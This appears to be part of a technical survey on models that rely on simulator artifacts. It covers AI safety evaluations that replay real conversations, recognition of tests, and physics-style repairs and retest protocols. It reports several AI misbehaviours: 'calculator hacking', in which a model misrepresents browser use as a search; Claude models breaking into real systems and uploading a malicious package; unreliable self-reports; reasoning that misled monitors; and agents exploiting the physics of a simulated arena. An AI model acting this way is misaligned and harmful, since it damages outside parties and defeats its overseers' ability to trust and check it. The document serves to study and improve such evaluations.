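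The forecasts of exact rates are less impressive. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the correlation partly reflects lasting differences between categories, since some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the model was already in use. They then compared the forecasts with the assumption that rates would not change from GPT-5.2. Replaying was closer in 11 of 20 categories and was not more accurate overall, but it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially.

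Replayed conversations also looked much less like tests. GPT-5.2 generated the replies, and separate copies of it looked for signs of recognition.

| | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts identified as tests when asked | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning discusses how others will oversee or score the model | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

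Rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use on all three measures. In traditional tests, the model often recognised the test from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations gave better forecasts than traditional tests, but this does not show that recognition distorted the traditional tests, because their prompts were also much less typical.

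### Why some forecasts were wrong

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been much closer.

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real one, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. If F is the original forecast, R is the real rate, and S is the rate in this second replay, then:

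F/R = (S/R) × (F/S)

S/R measures the error from the environment, because the model and the conversations come from the same release. F/S measures the error from using GPT-5.2's conversations, because the model and the replay environment stay the same. The two errors can cancel. If the environment halves the rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast is exactly right.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. Without its contribution, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software used in the real product. They have since fixed that difference. An evaluator can look for this problem before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the resulting rate with the model's known real rate.

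Tools are harder to reproduce, because a coding agent's next step may depend on files, services and earlier commands. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. A separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees therefore used a language model to simulate the tools' replies. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, past replies to similar commands, and read-only versions of network services.

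With all this material, the realism win rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The figure may be too high, because GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the result. The judge also compared only the last turn of each session, which followed the same real opening in both versions.

### What replaying conversations can miss

Rare failures may not appear in the sample. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and then correcting the estimated rate, but this works only if evaluators know which conversations are risky.

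Old conversations also cannot show what people will ask once a model gains new abilities or tools. The main study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. It generated only one reply per conversation, so it could not detect misbehaviour that develops over many turns. Preliminary tests with more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

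Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later analysis showed that an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one, fairly common behaviour. Hidden intentions are harder to detect because the grader relies on the model's reasoning to reveal them.

Outside researchers lack the recent private conversations that gave the best results. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own data. The WildChat forecasts were still right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, better than chance.

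### Models that treated real systems as simulated

A model can also make the opposite mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to find a secret on a fictional company's machine and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the separate UK AISI case described earlier, the evaluators had provided internet access deliberately, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

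In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Mythos 5 used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's.

In July, Anthropic said the models treated real systems as part of the exercise because of their instructions. By its September assessment, Anthropic was no longer confident about what the models had believed. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the tool results one at a time, judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

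The researchers then edited the transcripts and let the models continue. The table shows how often the models went on to act against the real systems.

| Model | Edit | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, before committing to the upload | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificates | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A statement that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
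| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's message prohibiting access | 0% |

Signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 described it as possibly real from about 11% to 88%, but did not change the model's actions. Its descriptions and actions were largely unrelated until the evidence became unambiguous, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of runs. Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, and evidence that it lacked permission stopped it. An evaluator who varied only how real the target looked would have missed the effect of permission.

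The models' reports of their own beliefs were unreliable. Asked about harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm 27% of the time when promised that the operators would not read its answer, and 13% of the time without that promise. Its reasoning also misled automated monitors. One type that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the incident because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated.

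Anthropic also recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before acting, the two newer models always described the environment as simulated, which was correct this time. The test therefore cannot show whether they would have stopped on a real system or found reasons to call it simulated too.

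### Adapting the physicists' tests to a system that can reason about them

Changing one property at a time remains the most direct test of reliance. But a language model, unlike a physicist's network, may take an unusual sentence as a sign that it is being tested. An evaluator should therefore also make an irrelevant edit of similar length in the same place, as a control. The position of an edit can also affect the result. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40% if it came three turns earlier.

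A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass in any number of simulators, so cross-simulator tests lose much of their value. These tests can still reveal other kinds of dependence. In Alt's experiments, the rate of unsafe actions across all six models rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm, although the models had the same information about the hazard. The three open-weight models accounted for the increase. Changing the harness on an earlier version of the benchmark made little difference, with 35 unsafe episodes in one harness and 38 in the other.

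Two-sample tests work well for finding unrealistic transcripts, but the classifier should be a separate copy of the model, because asking the tested model about realism during the run could make it more likely to treat the run as a test. Steering resembles the physicists' searches for harmful perturbations and has the same weakness: it may put the model in a state that no real conversation would produce. Physicists can use known measurement errors to limit their searches. Researchers have no such limit for a model's activations, but they can at least record how much activations vary across real conversations and keep the steering within that range.

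Comparing predictions with real outcomes is the method least affected by whether the model recognises the test. It works best for behaviour that is common and safe enough to observe in real use. For dangerous actions, evaluators can show the model recorded output from real systems and block its next action, as long as the block doesn't suggest a test.

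## Repairing a model and testing it again

When a test shows that a model relies on an artifact, its developers usually change the model or its training until it passes. Passing is then weak evidence that the model no longer relies on the artifact, because the developers designed the repair around the test. For example, if a classifier trained on one simulator also does well on a second, the result is informative because the classifier could have failed. Once developers train it on both simulators until its answers agree, it will almost certainly pass the same test, regardless of how it would perform on a third simulator or on the target. Most repairs also make the model's estimates less precise, and some change the quantity it estimates.

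### Removing inputs and widening the simulator

The simplest repair is to withhold the part of the input that carries the artifact. Bayer and colleagues did this by blurring their maps, which removed the bias but widened the error bars. Ni and colleagues note that cosmologists have traditionally used only large scales, where supernovae and black holes have little effect, and that this usually discards a lot of data that could tighten their estimates. Changing the withheld details can no longer alter the model's answer, so testers have to look for artifacts in the remaining input.

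Developers can instead vary the doubtful property during training, so that it predicts the answer less well. Robot developers do this when they randomise friction or lighting. If the simulator in the two-cue example sets the artifact at random in half of the cases, the artifact agrees with the label 72.5% of the time instead of 95%, which is less often than the genuine cue (80%). A retrained classifier follows the genuine cue whenever the two conflict, and its accuracy on the target rises from 50% to 80%. But the artifact still affects its confidence, which is 91% when the cues agree and 60% when they conflict, although on the target the classifier is right 80% of the time in both cases. A tester who changed the artifact and recorded only the answer would conclude that the reliance had gone. Setting the artifact at random in every case would remove the remaining reliance.

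This works only if someone knows which property to vary and varies it widely enough. *MA-SBI* (2026) describes a method that adds artificial noise to the simulated data. The method succeeded on a benchmark where the real data differed from the simulated data by small, roughly additive errors, but largely failed on one where the differences were larger than the added noise.

Varying more properties also makes the answer harder to infer. Ni and colleagues trained a network on IllustrisTNG simulations that varied 28 parameters instead of six. Its average error for σ₈ was 6.0%, compared with 2.4% for the earlier network, while its error for Ωₘ barely changed (3.0% and 3.4%). They suggest that some of the added parameters imitate the effect of σ₈. Part of the increase comes from harder test cases, because each network's test cases were as varied as its training data. The 2.4% figure was also too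 optimistic, because the earlier simulations fixed 22 parameters whose true values are uncertain. De Santi and colleagues also trained a network on simulations that varied 28 parameters, and it still did poorly on other suites.

### Hiding which simulator produced the data

Developers with several simulators can train a network to ignore whatever distinguishes them. Jo, Genel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Astrid, and Eagle*, call their version MIEST, for "model-insensitive estimator". It infers Ωₘ and σ₈ from maps of neutral hydrogen, and its training alternates between two steps:

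1. One part of the network compresses each map into a summary, and another part estimates the two parameters and their uncertainties from it. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss below.
2. A separate classifier learns to tell from the summary whether the map came from IllustrisTNG or SIMBA.

loss = error of the estimates + error of the stated uncertainties − β × H + γ × I

H is the classifier's error, so training favors summaries that the classifier gets wrong. I measures how much information the summary keeps about the map, and β and γ set the strength of the two penalties.

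The penalties worked as intended. A classifier that used the summaries to distinguish the two simulators had an AUROC of 0.97 without the penalties and 0.53, close to chance, with them. Jo and colleagues then tested the network on ASTRID and EAGLE, two suites that had supplied no training data. The table gives the average relative errors, first for the networks they selected for accuracy on the training suites and then averaged over many networks. The selected network's errors with the penalties are calculated from the improvements reported in the paper.

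| | Selected network, without penalties | Selected network, with penalties | Average, without | Average, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ωₘ on ASTRID | 14.1% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 14.1% |
| Ωₘ on EAGLE | 18.3% | 16.3% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| σ₈ on ASTRID | 20.2% | 10.7% | 14.5% | 12.8% |
| σ₈ on EAGLE | 12.9% | 9.2% | 12.7% | 11.8% |

The paper's headline improvement on the unseen suites is about 17% for Ωₘ and 38% for σ₈, but the averages imply only about 2% and 9%. Much of the difference comes from the selected network without penalties, whose σ₈ error on ASTRID was unusually high.

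Always guessing 0.8 for σ₈, the middle of its range, would give an average relative error of about 12.9%, and the average network with penalties is barely better than that on either unseen suite. The average bias in σ₈ fell from 0.13 to 0.02 on ASTRID, but always guessing 0.8 would also give almost no average bias. For Ωₘ, always guessing 0.3 would be off by 44% on average, so the networks clearly learned something that transfers.

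The repair also reduced precision on the training suites. The selected network's σ₈ error rose from 4.2% to 7.4% on IllustrisTNG and from 4.9% to 7.9% on SIMBA, though its Ωₘ error barely changed.

Across more than a hundred networks trained with the penalties, the classifier almost always performed close to chance, but the networks' accuracy on the unseen suites varied considerably. Summaries that hide the simulator are therefore poor evidence that the estimates will transfer. Jo and colleagues also tried four strengths of penalty. As the penalty grew stronger, the errors on ASTRID and EAGLE fell and then rose. Choosing the best strength would require looking at those errors, so ASTRID and EAGLE would no longer be independent tests.

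### When two simulators agree but the error remains

Particle physicists often run a classifier on jets from two simulators, PYTHIA and HERWIG, and use the difference in its performance as an estimate of the simulators' error. Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, argue that training a classifier to treat the two alike removes the only means of estimating the error and may leave the error as large as before.

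Ghosh and Nachman tested this on a classifier that identifies jets from W bosons using seven features. They trained one version on PYTHIA alone. They trained another on PYTHIA and HERWIG, against a network that predicted from the classifier's output which program had produced each jet. They kept a third program, SHERPA, out of the training. With the threshold set to keep 10% of the W jets, background rejection differed between PYTHIA and HERWIG by about 40% for the first version and 20% for the second. The difference between PYTHIA and SHERPA was nearly the same for both versions, so a physicist without SHERPA would have halved the stated uncertainty without justification. The second version was also worse at rejecting background.

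Their second experiment concerned the factorisation scale, an arbitrary number in calculations that stop after a few terms. They trained a classifier to be insensitive to this scale, which reduced its sensitivity to the scale by half or more. But the difference between its results and those from a calculation that included the next term stayed about the same or grew, and its background rejection fell by about half.

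For example, suppose a classifier lets through 100 background events according to PYTHIA, and its output depends on two properties of a jet, A and B. HERWIG differs from PYTHIA only in A, which adds 40 events. Real jets differ from PYTHIA half as much in A, which adds 20 events, and also differ in B, which adds 10. The repair cuts the classifier's dependence on A to a tenth of what it was, and its dependence on B doubles to make up for the lost information.

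| | Stated uncertainty (HERWIG minus PYTHIA) | True error (real jets minus PYTHIA) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 40 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| After the repair | 4 | 2 + 20 = 22 |

The true error has fallen by about a quarter, so the repair helped somewhat. But the error was within the stated uncertainty before the repair, and now it is more than five times that uncertainty.

Ghosh and Nachman argue that adding SHERPA to the training would not solve the problem, because without a complete list of the ways the simulators could be wrong, there will always be another variation outside the training. They accept that the repair would be legitimate if such a list existed and each entry had a clear statistical meaning. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) proposes something close to this for calculations that stop early. It gives each independent source of error its own parameter, with a true but unknown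 value, and varies those parameters instead of the arbitrary scales. *Theory Uncertainties in the Extraction of αₛ from Drell-Yan* (2025) adds that varying the scales is a poor way to estimate the error because it cannot show how errors in different quantities are correlated. These proposals address the problem in the second experiment better than the one in the first, because PYTHIA and HERWIG use different models of hadronisation, and varying the parameters of one model may not reproduce the other.

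Under this argument, a physicist can still use the repaired classifier if its uncertainty comes from something outside the repair. In the example, keeping the old uncertainty of 40 events would have been safe.

### Adapting to unlabelled data from the target

Developers who have real data without answers can train a network so that its summaries of real and simulated data look alike. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, write the loss as:

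average of −log q(θ | s(x)) + λ × distance between real and simulated summaries

The distance can be the MMD, or it can come from a classifier that the network tries to confuse, as in MIEST.

Whether this helps depends on why the data differ. Suppose a network estimates parcel weights from scale readings. Simulated parcels weigh 10 kg on average, but the real readings average 12 kg. The scale may read 2 kg too high, or the real parcels may be 2 kg heavier. Unlabelled readings look the same either way. Matching the summaries makes the network treat a typical real parcel like a typical simulated one, so it estimates 10 kg in both cases. That is correct if the scale is faulty, but if the parcels are heavier, the estimate is no longer a weight in kilograms and shows only how a parcel compares with the average one. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* warns that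 adaptation can corrupt the definition of the parameters in this way.

Elsemüller and colleagues found both outcomes with a network that reconstructs handwritten digits from blurred images. The "real" digits either came from a different collection with smaller margins, which made the prior wrong, or had passed through a worse camera. The table compares an ordinary network with one trained against a classifier.

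| What differed in the "real" images | Distance between summaries | Error of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Digits from another collection | 0.249 → 0.016 | 0.252 → 0.344 |
| More blur | 0.089 → 0.012 | 0.169 → 0.110 |
| 10% of pixels turned black or white | 0.374 → 0.013 | 0.326 → 0.207 |
| Two rows turned black | 0.457 → 0.014 | 0.326 → 0.173 |

The summaries moved close together every time, but the error rose when the digits themselves were different. Perfect alignment can be a bad sign, because a summary that is identical for every image aligns perfectly but contains no information. A heavy penalty on the MMD reduced it to zero in all four cases, but the error was much higher than the ordinary network's in two of them and practically the same in the other two.

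Accuracy on simulated data does not reveal such failures. In a simpler experiment, one adapted network did well on simulated data but failed badly on the target data. Elsemüller and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the adapted network with an unadapted one to see whether the summaries have moved closer together and whether simulations from the new posterior match the real observations better. The second check gave the right result in all four cases in the digit experiment's table, but it would give the wrong one in the parcel example. If the scale reads 2 kg too high, a 10 kg parcel gives a real reading of 12 kg. The adapted network correctly estimates 10 kg, but the simulator turns this into a reading of 10 kg, which doesn't match the real one. The unadapted network wrongly estimates 12 kg, and its simulated reading matches perfectly.

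### Correcting with known answers or an error model

A few parcels of known weight would settle the matter. RoPE, a method for inference networks, uses such labelled observations in two steps:

1. For each real observation with known parameters, run the simulator with those parameters. Adjust the summary network until its summary of the real observation matches that of the simulated one.
2. Match a batch of new real observations to simulated ones with similar summaries, and give each real observation a weighted mixture of the posteriors of its matches.

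Because of the second step, the posterior for an observation can depend on the other observations in its batch. *MA-SBI* reports that RoPE failed with only three test observations. RoPE also assumes that a real observation adds no information about the parameters once the simulated data are known. Ruhlmann and colleagues' correction avoids this assumption.

In *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the labelled pairs and a larger unlabelled set together, so that the network can handle one new observation at a time. They used between 10 and 1,000 labelled observations from a simulated pendulum and two laboratory rigs. Their method was usually more accurate than RoPE applied to single observations, and with many labels it matched RoPE applied to the whole test set. Adaptation without labels failed completely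 when misspecification was severe. On problems with little misspecification, the correction had no clear advantage.

The labels themselves may be wrong. Senouf and colleagues also used 200 labelled blood-pressure recordings to estimate how much blood patients' hearts pumped. Their method put more probability on the measured values than any alternative did, but those values, including the test labels, contain measurement and timing errors.

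Particle physicists can sometimes use control data instead. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that correcting a simulation with such data removed the errors that mattered for inference.

Without labels, developers can model the discrepancy between simulated and real data. The method in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* assumes that real data are simulated data plus noise, and learns the noise from unlabelled observations. On an epidemic simulator with delayed weekend reports, it improved a coverage score, for which 0 is ideal, from −0.45 (severe overconfidence) to 0.05. It also reduced the average error from 0.67 to 0.44. On a pendulum with noisier measurements than expected, the posteriors became too wide and the error rose from 0.06 to 0.09.

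The method depends on the assumed form of the noise. The two forms in the paper are centred on the simulator's output, so neither can represent a scale that always reads 2 kg too high. The method also gave poor coverage with very few observations, and slightly wide posteriors when the simulator was right. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (2022) reports the same slight widening with an earlier error model. According to Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, none of the earlier neural methods has a theoretical guarantee of robustness. Their own method has one, but only against outliers.

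### Realism judges and known exploits

Ghosh and Nachman's argument applies equally to safety tests that developers revise to score better with a realism judge, as in critique refinement. Suppose a simulated office has ten giveaways and the judge detects six. Removing those six could raise the realism win rate to 50%, but a tested model that detects the other four would still recognise every test. The rise in the win rate reflects only the removal of giveaways that the judge could detect. A judge that wasn't used for the revisions is a better check, especially if it comes from a different developer and is at least as capable as the tested model.

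The revisions can also give the model fewer reasons to misbehave, as critique refinement did for GPT-5.5, so evaluators should report how often the model still had an opportunity to misbehave in the test.

Training an agent not to use known exploits raises a similar problem. The hide-and-seek designers penalised agents for leaving the arena, and the agents later found other ways to exploit the physics. Developers can test whether such training generalises by penalising only some of the exploits they know about. Suppose they know of twelve, penalise eight, and keep four for testing. If the agent's use of the eight falls from 30% of episodes to 1%, but its use of the other four stays at 28%, it has learned to avoid only the exploits that were penalised. If both fall, the training has probably generalised, at least to exploits similar to the penalised ones.

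### A protocol for the retest

1. Before starting the repair, set aside one simulator, one judge and some real data, preferably with known answers. Nobody should use them to train the model, choose the strength of a penalty or decide when to stop. The simulator should differ from the others in the component under suspicion.
2. Make the repair and choose its settings with everything else, then freeze the model.
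3. Repeat the one-property interventions from before the repair, recording confidence as well as answers. Include properties that the model used to ignore, because a model that loses one cue may rely more on another, as the classifier did with property B.
4. Run the reserved tests once. If the model fails and its developers repair it again, they have used the result to guide the repair, so the next retest needs fresh material.
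5. Report the change in bias beside the change in precision, with the score of a constant guess for comparison.

Choosing the best of several repairs by their scores on the reserved tests inflates the chosen repair's score, even when nobody trains on those tests. The same happens when choosing among robot policies.

There must also be enough reserved data to reveal a failure. With 20 labelled observations, regions that should contain the true value 90% of the time will contain it 18 times on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. A network whose actual coverage is only 80% would average 16 and could easily pass the test.

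Bias and precision are best considered together because a repair can reduce bias while making estimates less precise. Suppose it reduces a network's bias from 0.05 to 0.01 but increases the scatter of its estimates from 0.02 to 0.05. The typical error, √(bias² + scatter²), falls only from 0.054 to 0.051, so the estimates are hardly more accurate. But if the network's stated uncertainty equals its scatter, the mean chi-squared falls from 7.3 to 1.0, which means the stated uncertainties are now about right.
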